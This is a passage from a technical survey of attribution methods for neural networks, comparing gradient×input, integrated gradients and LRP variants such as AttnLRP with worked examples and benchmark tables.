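Existing methods use this freedom differently. Golden's earlier version handles SwiGLU by detaching the whole SiLU branch, so in the unit with g = 1 and u = 2 it gives g nothing and u the full 1.46. LibraGrad gives each 0.73. Both splits add up exactly to the output, and so would any other split whose weights sum to one, even if one weight is negative. A language model has thousands of these units in each layer, and one could choose the weights separately for every unit.

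For a ReLU network without biases, there is good reason to prefer the matrix given by the gradient, because it is the only one that reproduces the output at every input in a neighbourhood. It is unique because two linear maps that agree throughout an open region are identical. In general, no single matrix does this for a transformer, so we have to choose between the candidates in another way, such as by how well they predict the effect of removing a word.

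In a different kind of experiment, Golden takes the matrix from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated sentence and mixes the result into the model's processing of that sentence. In three examples with three models, the continuation then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. For example, "Here is a painting of the" continued with the bridge instead of a scene with two people. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic content.

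They do contain information about the bridge, but so would many other matrices. For a single input vector x, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² reproduces the output y exactly but contains no information about how the model works. Applied to another vector, it returns a multiple of y, which could also push the model towards "bridge". The three examples therefore don't show that the detached Jacobian is a better explanation than other matrices that reproduce the same output.

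### Later methods built on constant weights

Attribution patching allows a more demanding test, because researchers can compare its estimates with the effects of real replacements. *RelP* (2025) keeps the difference between the original and replacement activations but multiplies it by coefficients from LRP instead of the gradient. The test ran eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families on 100 prompts in which the model has to identify which of two people receives an object. RelP's estimates were closer to the real effects than those from the gradient, particularly for the outputs of feedforward layers and for the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

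Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching on the running vector, in GPT-2 without LayerNorm, and found no improvement. This is compatible with the RelP result, because RelP changes the backward pass at several kinds of nonlinearity and not only at the norms.

ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method for language models, also treats the attention weights and the normalization divisor as constants. This lets it write a logit as a sum of contributions from each layer and token position. To trace these contributions back to the input words, it uses a separate measure based on distances between vectors, so its final scores are not simply GI on a detached model. The attribution graphs that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 trace how interpretable features inside a language model affect one another. They hold the same two quantities constant, which makes each feature's direct effect on a later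 one linear.

For images, *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea. It writes a layer as L(X) · X plus a bias, where the map L(X) depends on the input, and splits the layer's derivative into two parts. It keeps L(X) itself and drops the part that describes how L changes with X, which amounts to detaching L(X).

On vision transformers, the part they keep often shows a grid along the borders of the model's image patches. They suppress this grid by making maps for 50 copies of the image, each slightly rotated and with a little noise added, then rotating the maps back and averaging them. On ViT-B, the highest score fell inside the object in 60.2 per cent of cases, compared with 32.7 for GI and 39.9 for IG. On a newer model, DeiT III, the figures were 65.8, 30.0 and 31.7.

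Some of this gain comes from the averaging. The clearest evidence is from B-cos networks. Their own explanations already treat the input-dependent factor as a constant, yet DAVE still raised the result on a B-cos vision transformer from 79.7 to 84.0 per cent. Averaging also lets the attention pattern differ from copy to copy, so the final map reflects several patterns.

### No credit for queries and keys

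The main objection to these methods is that they ignore how the inputs determine where attention goes. In the attention head with q = 5, removing the query would lower the output from 2 to 1, yet the query scores zero. Similarly, when a language model answers a question about a long document, the words of the question can help determine which passage the model attends to, but they get no credit for this if attention is held constant.

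Ali and colleagues used their rules to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They ranked names by how far each pushed the model towards a positive or negative verdict. The ranking showed no consistent difference between male and female names, but common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed hardest towards a positive verdict. The most negative names included "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein". Because the rules hold attention constant, this kind of audit would miss a name that changed the verdict only by redirecting attention to other words.

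One reply is that the scores explain the network only given the attention pattern that actually occurred. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts backward attribution as a game between two players, also holds attention constant and describes its result this way. Arras and colleagues defend constant LSTM gates with a similar distinction between information and what controls its flow.

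That distinction doesn't always hold. In the attention head, changing q from −1 to 1 raises the output from 0.24 to 1.76 while both tokens stay the same. This change affects the output only through the attention weights. The AH-rule attributes the increase to x₂, whose score rises from 0.24 to 1.76 although x₂ hasn't changed. The scores are accurate for a fixed attention pattern but misleading about why two inputs produced different outputs.

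A second reply is that holding attention constant works better in practice. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that letting the full gradient through the attention blocks of a ViT-B made the scores worse at locating the object, with the localization measure falling from 0.711 to 0.624. This is a good reason not to use the full gradient there. But that gradient also counts interactions more than once and vanishes when attention saturates, so the comparison doesn't show that queries and keys should get no credit.

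In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) divide an attention head's relevance among its values, queries and keys, using weights that sum to one. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens, and then zeroing all the others instead. The results below are the probability of the correct word when only the top-ranked tokens are kept minus its probability when only they are zeroed, so higher is better. DePass, one of the methods they compared, follows each component forward through an otherwise frozen network.

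| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The advantage over DePass is large on all three datasets, but it may not come from the queries and keys, because Jantsch and colleagues also divide relevance between the two branches of each SwiGLU unit. They didn't compare their method with Ali and colleagues' rules. Jantsch and colleagues also approximate the softmax, giving up exact conservation for a more stable gradient.

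## Propagation rules that pass relevance through softmax and products

A backward method needs two additional rules to assign relevance to queries and keys instead of treating attention weights as constants. The first divides relevance between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. The second passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the scores.

### Rescaling after each product

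Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, started from the fact that the usual LRP formula gives each factor of a product the full relevance, which doubles the total as in GI. They prove that the formula keeps the total when a network adds two sets of activations, but not in general when it multiplies two matrices. Their repair comes afterwards. If the formula gives the two inputs totals of U and V, and the relevance to be shared is R, the corrected totals are

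R · |U| / (|U| + |V|) and R · |V| / (|U| + |V|)

and the individual scores within each input shrink or grow to match.

For a matrix product, U and V both equal R, so the correction halves every score. It has a larger effect at residual connections, where Chefer and colleagues also apply it because the ordinary shares can become very large. Suppose a residual value of 101 is added to a branch output of −100. If the sum, 1, also has a relevance of 1, the ordinary shares are 101 and −100. The corrected shares, 0.502 and 0.498, are much easier to handle, but the branch now has a positive score, although removing it would raise the sum from 1 to 101. This happens in every such case because both corrected totals always have the sign of R.

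Arras and colleagues object that this method enforces conservation artificially, by normalizing the relevance after computing it. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, accept that the total is right but say that the normalization step doesn't follow from the Taylor approximation behind most LRP rules. The objection hardly matters for products, because their own derivation also gives each factor half the relevance. It is stronger for residual connections, where the method gets the right total by giving one branch relevance of the wrong sign.

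The final scores in Chefer and colleagues' method don't sum to the output. The method multiplies each attention map's relevance by the map's gradient, drops the negative values, averages over heads and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The final map can rank tokens, but it can't show that a token counted against a class.

### The rules of AttnLRP

AttnLRP replaces each nonlinear part of the network by a linear approximation. At the actual input this gives

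f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + b

where b is whatever the linear terms miss, like the implicit bias of a smooth activation. The rules differ mainly in what they do with b.

For a product of N factors, Achtibat and colleagues share b equally, and each factor gets 1/N of the relevance. The Shapley value with a zero baseline gives the same answer. In an attention head with output y = Σ pᵢxᵢ, the weight pᵢ and the token xᵢ therefore each get

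½ · (pᵢxᵢ / y) · R(y)

If the tokens are vectors, the weight adds up its shares over all coordinates. The product of query and key follows the same rule.

For the softmax, they leave b where it is. The score sᵢ gets

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · [R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σₖ R(pₖ)]

and the remainder stays with a hidden bias. They justify this by the softmax's default share of 1/n per token, which doesn't depend on the scores.

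Relevance passes unchanged through GELU, SiLU and the division in a normalization layer. For normalization this is the LN-rule again, which Achtibat and colleagues derive from a linear approximation at zero. The derivation gives the rule little support because the approximation can be very inaccurate. For RMSNorm at (3, 4) with ε = 10⁻⁵, it gives a first output of about 949 instead of 0.849. The derivation still produces the rule only because, at zero, each output depends on a single activation, which then gets all the relevance however bad the approximation is.

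Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP's transformer rules are equivalent to Gradient×Input with a slightly modified backward pass. To implement the rule for products, one splits each product into two equal halves and treats one half as a constant in the backward pass. This halves the product's gradients without changing its value. The softmax keeps its ordinary gradient. Implemented this way, AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as in its original toolbox.

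### What happens to the missing relevance

The head with tokens x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 and query q = 1 shows how much relevance the softmax keeps. Its output is 1.762, all from p₂x₂.

1. The product rule gives p₂ and x₂ 0.881 each.
2. The softmax rule passes 2 · (0.881 − 0.881²) = 0.210 from p₂ to the second score. The first score is zero and gets nothing.
3. The second score is q · x₂, so q and x₂ get 0.105 each.

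The final scores are 0.10 for q and 0.99 for x₂. They sum to 1.09, so 38 per cent of the output is missing. The table shows the same calculation for two other queries.

| Query | Output | AttnLRP (q, x₂) | Sum | AH-rule (q, x₂) | Occlusion (q, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | (0.10, 0.99) | 1.09 | (0, 1.76) | (0.76, 1.76) |
| −1 | 0.24 | (−0.10, 0.01) | −0.09 | (0, 0.24) | (−0.76, 0.24) |
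| 5 | 2.00 | (0.0002, 1.0002) | 1.00 | (0, 2.00) | (1.00, 2.00) |

There is a simple formula behind the sums. The tokens get ½y directly, and the attention weights get the other ½y. Adding the softmax rule over all scores gives ½ Σ pᵢsᵢ(xᵢ − y), which is half the covariance of scores and tokens, so

total = ½ · [y + Cov(s, x)]

GI's total for the same head is y + 2 Cov(s, x). AttnLRP conserves the output only if the covariance equals the output, and its total can still have the wrong sign, as the second row shows.

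You et al. describe the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally, while Arras et al. say that the softmax rule does not conserve it and interpret the gap as the share of a bias. The arithmetic supports Arras et al. The description by You et al. holds only if the hidden bias counts as a recipient of relevance, which is how Achtibat et al. see it.

Only part of this gap is a bias, because only the default share, 0.50 here, is independent of the scores. The hidden bias absorbs 0.67 at q = 1 and 1.00 at q = 5, and the extra 0.17 and 0.50 are effects of the actual scores that the linear approximation misses. At q = 5 the query raises the weight on x₂ from 0.50 to almost 1, and the rule attributes nearly all of that increase to the bias. Achtibat and colleagues recognize that relevance stops at a saturated softmax, but they consider the problem solved inside attention because the value still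 gets its half.

That half can be too small to rank words correctly. Suppose another word adds 1.5 to the output directly, without passing through the head. AttnLRP gives that word 1.5 and x₂ only 0.99, although removing x₂ would lower the output more (by 1.76). The AH-rule ranks the two correctly. AttnLRP gives the query a small score, but in doing so it underweights everything that arrives through attention relative to everything that bypasses it.

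One could instead return the missing relevance to the scores. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) divides the constant part of the approximation equally among them. In the example, each score would get an additional 0.34, including the first, which is zero. This restores the sum but causes a problem at the next propagation step. In a real head, a score is a sum over many coordinates and can be close to zero because large terms cancel. If the terms are 3 and −2.999, their sum is 0.001, and LRP-ε with a negligible ε turns a relevance of 0.34 into shares of roughly 1,000 and −1,000.

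Chefer and colleagues pass each weight's relevance straight to its own score, which carries the same risk. This shortcut also ignores the fact that every softmax output depends on all the inputs. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses propagation rules for softmax and products in models that take both images and text as input, rejects it for that reason.

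Achtibat and colleagues tried both alternatives on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, using a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest. With either alternative, relevance scores reached about 10¹⁵ and the maps looked like noise. The scores stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and with constant attention. Leaving relevance at the softmax is therefore a sensible way to keep scores from exploding, even if "bias" is a poor name for some of that relevance.

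### How much the softmax rule contributes

Achtibat and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves. For questions about a passage, they instead measured how often the top-scoring token fell inside the marked answer, assuming that the model took its answer from there. Higher scores are better in every column.

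| Method | Photographs (ViT-B-16) | Film reviews (LLaMA 2) | Wikipedia text (LLaMA 2) | Questions (Mixtral) | Questions (Flan-T5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| IG | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Constant attention | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

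AttnLRP is best or tied for best throughout. The IG figures are less reliable than the others because Achtibat and colleagues used only 20 steps, and in networks with normalization layers even 50 steps can leave nearly all of the output unaccounted for.

On the photographs, almost none of AttnLRP's gain comes from how it handles attention. AttnLRP used the γ-rule there, which reduces noise by giving more weight to contributions that have the same sign as their sum. When Achtibat and colleagues combined the γ-rule with constant attention, the combination scored 6.06, against 6.19 for AttnLRP. They found similarly small differences on two larger vision transformers, and they recommend skipping the softmax in such models if speed matters.

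For language models, the constant factors were replaced with the AttnLRP rules one kind of layer at a time. Mixtral has an additional softmax, used to choose which of several feedforward layers, called experts, process a token.

| Layers using AttnLRP's rules | Film reviews (LLaMA 2) | Wikipedia text (LLaMA 2) | Questions (Mixtral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
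| Attention and gated feedforward layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Attention, gated layers and expert routing | – | – | 0.96 |

About half of the gain on LLaMA 2 comes from sharing relevance between the two branches of the gated layers, which involves no softmax. Flan-T5 was tested without this sharing and improved only from 0.90 to 0.94. The attention rules help in these tests, but they change both how relevance is split between weights and values and how it passes through the softmax.

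AttnLRP also assigns relevance to individual neurons. In the language model Phi-1.5, Achtibat and colleagues used it to find one neuron that responds to text about cold places and another that responds to sweets. When they switched off the first and amplified the second, the model continued "Ice bears live in the" with a candy store. But both neurons are in feedforward layers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the softmax rule.

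### Bracketing changes the scores

You et al. (2025) tested the product rule on f = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A computer multiplies two numbers at a time, so it has to multiply one pair first.

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ · x₂) · x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁ · (x₂ · x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The factor multiplied last gets half of the output, and the other two share the rest. The order of multiplication doesn't change the function, so equal splitting breaks implementation invariance. AttnLRP's general rule for N factors would assign 8 to each factor, as IG and the Shapley value do, but only if the software recognized the three factors as one product.

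Attention contains such a product of query, key and value. The softmax in the middle prevents regrouping, but some models use linear attention, which omits the softmax. You et al. built two linear-attention networks with shared weights that differed only in the order of their matrix multiplications, and trained them to recognize handwritten digits. The networks computed the same function, with 85 per cent accuracy, yet their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. IG gave identical scores for both.

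IG's scores were invariant but still didn't match occlusion. Their correlation with it was −0.37, while AttnLRP's was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. You et al. conclude that implementation invariance is necessary for a faithful method but not sufficient. They also suspect that the bracketing problem affects ordinary attention, but the experiment can't show this because the softmax fixes the order.

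### Agreement with leave-one-out

For ordinary attention, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with constant attention on BERT, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews from the SST and IMDB datasets. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also ran deletion tests. In the table, "top first" summarizes the output as they removed tokens from the highest score to the lowest, so lower is better. "Gap" is the result for the opposite order minus the top-first result, so higher is better.

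| Method | SST correlation | SST top first | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB top first | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.25 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.26 | −3.02 | 6.75 |

On SST, constant attention agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, which You et al. take as evidence that the softmax rule is a major source of error. On IMDB the difference is 0.01. They think this may be because IMDB's longer reviews contain more correlated words.

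The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because treating attention as constant also gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. In the example with a word that bypasses the head, that change alone would correct the ranking. A version that gave the values half of the relevance but didn't propagate the other half through the softmax could separate the two effects.

Leave-one-out is also an odd standard because it does worse than both LRP methods in the deletion tests, with a gap on IMDB of 3.14, less than half of theirs. If a review praises a film in ten places, deleting any one of them may barely change the model's output, and leave-one-out would then give all ten low scores. A method that matched it perfectly would have the same flaw. You and colleagues themselves point out that masking tokens can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

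Neither method is consistently better on the deletion tests either. When the highest-scoring tokens are deleted first, AttnLRP does clearly better than constant attention on SST (0.05 against 0.22) but worse on IMDB.

There may also be a technical problem. You et al. scale each set of scores to sum to one before correlating them. Dividing by a negative sum reverses every sign, and AttnLRP's sum can be negative when the output is positive, as it is for q = −1 in the two-token head. They don't report how often this happened.

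Their layer-by-layer experiment is more useful in practice. They replaced AttnLRP's attention rules with constant attention in one layer of BERT at a time, then in growing groups of layers from either end. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. On SST, changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10 of 12. Using AttnLRP in the earlier layers and constant attention in the later ones might therefore work better than using either method throughout, at least by this standard.

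### One rule per operation

AttnLRP's original software requires a modified copy of each model it explains. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition, multiplication and softmax, so it works on any model built from these operations without changes to the model.

Software for training networks records every operation but saves only the values needed to compute the gradient. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software stores neither value, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones such a step, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It continues backward until it reaches stored values from which it can recompute a and b, then completes the division and all the steps that depend on it.

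DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92 per cent of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including Mamba and the speech model Whisper. The token it ranked highest was in the correct answer for 93.7 per cent of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1 per cent with Flan-T5-large. In a deletion test on the image classifier VGG, it scored 1.77, while a specialized LRP implementation scored 1.69.

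DynamicLRP takes its softmax and product rules from AttnLRP, so it also loses relevance at the softmax and depends on the order of multiplication. It depends on the order of addition too, because Lee and Millan Arias divide the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute values of its terms. For 3 − 1 + 2 = 4, ordinary LRP gives (3, −1, 2) whatever the order. With absolute values, adding the first two terms first gives (1.5, 0.5, 2), while adding the last two first gives (3, 0.33, 0.67). The −1 gets a positive score both times, as the branch of −100 does under the correction of Chefer and colleagues.

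Bakish and colleagues add rules for position encodings, which the methods above leave out. Suppose a word contributes 3 to an activation and its position contributes −1, so the activation is 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2. LRP-ε assigns 3 to the word and −1 to the position, so a complete explanation must include the −1, either separately or as part of the token's score.

### Integrated Gradients one module at a time

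IG's attributions add up to the change in an attention head's output without holding anything constant, so one option is to use IG instead of special rules wherever a network is nonlinear.

In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) do this for the layers of BERT. They split each layer into an attention module and a module containing everything else. A module's output is a vector, but IG explains a single number, so they apply it to the vector's distance from its baseline value. They scale the resulting scores to sum to one, multiply these shares along each path through the layer and add up the paths. The final shares also sum to one, but the scaling guarantees this whether or not they are right. Because a distance has no sign, the scores measure how much a token changed the vector, not whether it made a particular prediction more likely.

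Nguyen's IG-Lens keeps the sign because it explains the probability of one word, but it applies IG only from the final norm to the output.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. In the two-token head, with the query held at 1 and only the tokens explained, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1.76 from a baseline of zero. If both tokens start at 1 instead, x₁ scores −0.12 and x₂ scores 0.88, which sum to 0.76 because the output rises from 1 to 1.76. Only the second baseline shows that x₁ pulls the average down, but its scores account for less than half of the output.

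Suzuki and colleagues tested several baselines by checking how well the combined scores of the two modules agreed with IG for the whole layer. The baseline for attention mattered most, and the baseline for the second module made little difference. Agreement was best when the attention baseline replaced every token with the one whose output they were explaining. That token's own score is then always zero, because its baseline equals its actual value. They therefore estimate its score in another way and rescale all the scores to restore the total, which is open to the same objection as the correction by Chefer and colleagues.

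Agreement with IG for the whole layer is a fair test of how the layer is divided into modules, because the division can change the relevance scores. In the earlier example of x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (2, 3, 4), IG from a zero baseline gives each factor 8 if the whole product is one module. If x₁ · x₂ is one module and multiplying the result by x₃ is another, IG splits the relevance equally at each step and gives (6, 6, 12), as AttnLRP does.

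## How far attributions diverge in practice

Whether two methods agree depends partly on which property of their scores one compares. For the two-unit network with biases, GI gave (4, 2) and IG gave (1, 2). The signs match, but the methods rank the features in opposite order, and the scores sum to 6 for GI and 3 for IG.

### What one can compare

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they regard as disagreement between two explanations. All but one said that the sizes of scores from different methods aren't comparable. They cared about which features come top (21 of them), whether the signs match (19) and how the top features are ordered (18). The researchers turned these answers into six measures:

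| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The share of the top k features that both methods pick |
| Sign agreement | The share that both pick with the same sign |
| Rank agreement | The share that both put in the same position |
| Signed rank agreement | The share with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | How similar the two orderings are, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed) |
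| Pairwise rank agreement | The share of feature pairs that both put in the same order |

None of the six measures compares the sums of the two methods' scores. If a network is homogeneous of degree 2, the GI scores are exactly twice the IG scores, yet the two methods agree perfectly on every measure.

A method can also locate the object in an image even when its scores don't add up to the model's output. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) ran AttnLRP on vision transformers that merge image patches from stage to stage, without adding rules for the merging steps. The scores summed to 3.08 times the logit on Swin-B and to zero on PVT-v2, yet the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 98 per cent of images for Swin-B and 80 per cent for PVT-v2.

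Overlap figures mean little without the level expected by chance. If an input has seven features, any two sets of five share at least three, and two random sets of five share 71 per cent of their features on average. Measured agreement also depends on the type of correlation. In one comparison of unsigned attributions with a second signal in open language models, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.489 but a squared ordinary correlation of 0.108, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.33.

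Two maps that look alike can come from different calculations. When *Playing the Network Backward* randomized a network's weights layer by layer, the pixel maps sometimes stayed similar while the distribution of paths behind them changed.

### Sensitivity-n on networks from 2017

Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method satisfies Sensitivity-n, which requires the summed scores of any n features to match the effect of removing them together. For a given n, they removed 100 random sets of n features from an input and correlated the changes in output with the sums of the scores. They repeated this for a thousand inputs per dataset and for sets of up to about 80 per cent of the features. The correlation ignores scale, so doubling every score would not change it.

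On IMDB film reviews, all the methods coincided for a shallow fully connected network, with correlations near the maximum for almost every n. Each word contributes to that network's output regardless of its context, so there are no interactions between words for the methods to divide.

IG and DeepLIFT gave similar attributions on most other networks, especially simple ones such as those for MNIST digits and the small CIFAR-10 photographs. The gates in an LSTM made DeepLIFT's attributions differ from IG's, and sigmoid and softplus activations made LRP-ε's differ from those of the other methods. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output.

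Occlusion was by definition the best method for single features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. A digit classifier with sigmoid activations shows why. For an image of a zero, IG, unlike occlusion, gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit. Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels one at a time, highest score first. Removing them in occlusion's order changed the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, and IG's order changed it faster after that. They suggest that removing any single pixel from the middle had little effect, but removing several together had a larger one. Each method did better at the task closer to its definition.

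A similar test gives almost no signal on recent vision transformers. Nishankar and colleagues found average correlations between −0.07 and 0.09 for every combination of model and method, with a typical spread of 0.23 between images. They conclude that these models are too robust to masking for the test to distinguish between methods. The test's settings may also be partly responsible. In a related benchmark, the group used 20 random sets of 224 pixels per image, each covering less than half a per cent of the image. With 20 sets, correlations between two unrelated quantities would also have a spread of about 0.23.

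### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, text and images. Four use gradients: the plain gradient, GI, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The other two perturb the input. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled sets of features.

On a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, GI agreed strongly with IG, and the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. A linear model can produce the same split, as the investment example shows, because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while GI and IG measure contribution. The split is therefore not evidence for or against an effect of biases or gates.

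Krishna and colleagues also included logistic regression, whose logit is a linear function of the features. Disagreement was similar or stronger in their neural network than in logistic regression, depending on the measure. On measures where it was similar, the network's nonlinear parts probably don't explain the disagreement.

For text, they trained an LSTM to sort news articles by topic and compared the top 11 words of each explanation, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both explanations. Random orderings would match about two per cent of the time, but this measure can exaggerate disagreement because one word that moves up can displace all those below it. The plain gradient and GI shared 61 per cent of their top words. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's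 was between 0.2 and 0.4.

For the classifier ResNet-18 on photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored large segments of the image, whereas IG and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels. IG and SmoothGrad also measure different things from each other. These correlations therefore can't show that perturbation methods are more consistent than gradient methods.

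Krishna and colleagues cite Neely and colleagues (2021), who found that LIME, IG, DeepLIFT, two SHAP variants and attention-based explanations disagreed with one another when compared by rank correlation. Practitioners have no settled way to resolve such disagreements. When Krishna and colleagues showed them conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

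### A known answer: subject and verb

In the sentence "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. A good explanation of why a language model prefers "are" to "is" should therefore point to "keys". In 2025, Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of 29,000 natural sentences on this principle. They used only sentences the model got right, explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

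| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| GI | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
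| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

GI does slightly worse than random scores on GPT-2 Small. Its raw hit rate is highest on Llama, but random scores have a much lower hit rate on BERT, where GI does 2.5 to 3.5 times as well as they do.

The plain gradient uses the same backward pass as GI and does far better on BERT and GPT-2, so the gradients in those models do contain information about the subject. The two methods combine a token's embedding dimensions differently. GI adds up signed products, which nearly cancel behind a normalization layer, while the plain gradient takes a norm, which avoids cancellation. Cancellation can't be the full explanation for GI's poor results, because on Llama the plain gradient is close to chance as well. The plain gradient also had a small advantage in the comparison, since Arras and colleagues tried two norms and reported the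 better one.

The best method depends on the model family. ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2, while AttnLRP leads on Llama by a wide margin. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal, because the models consist of mostly similar components. Gated feedforward layers are one possible explanation, since Llama has them and GPT-2 doesn't, and sharing relevance between their branches produced about half of AttnLRP's gain on LLaMA 2. But AttnLRP also beats constant attention on BERT, which has no such layers. In the sample heatmaps for Llama, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the marker that opens the text, which would take one of the two top places and may help explain its weaker result on that model.

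The choice of measure changes some of these results. Constant attention narrowly beats ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models when the measure is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject (0.367 against 0.342 on the small model). The plain gradient overtakes AttnLRP on BERT base when the measure is the average of one divided by the subject's rank (0.718 against 0.705).

A fourth measure, which counts a token as correct if its score is positive inside the subject and zero or negative outside it, proved useless. The best method, GI, scored about 50 per cent, the same as random signs would. The plain gradient's norms are always positive, so its score (4 per cent on BERT and 15 per cent on GPT-2) is the share of tokens that belong to the subject.

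The "known answer" is uncertain. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to a different verb. Marking the right subjects raised ALTI-Logit's rank-based score on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81. Arras and colleagues used an automatic parser to find the subjects, and it also makes mistakes. A model may also rely on other words, such as "these" or "each", and a method that correctly reported this would score lower.

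Hit rates only set limits on how far two methods agree with each other. For ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on GPT-2 Small, the share of sentences in which both methods find the subject must be between 57 and 71 per cent.

### Direct comparisons on transformers

In September 2026 Nishankar and colleagues compared several attribution methods with Shapley values on three vision transformers. They divided each of 50 images into segments, estimated the segments' Shapley values from 64 random orders, and computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and those estimates. Their own method, HiLRP, holds attention weights and normalization divisors constant and adds a rule for merging patches.

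| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| IG | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Each figure has a margin of about 0.06. IG correlates poorly with Shapley values even though both satisfy conservation and give the same answer when features don't interact. Strong interactions between segments could explain the low correlation, but so could different baselines or too few integration steps. HiLRP has a higher correlation, 0.53, but would still order many segments differently from Shapley values.

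A method's success on one architecture is a poor guide to its success on another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based or hybrid networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the pixel with the highest attribution fell inside a box around the object. Between pairs of networks, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

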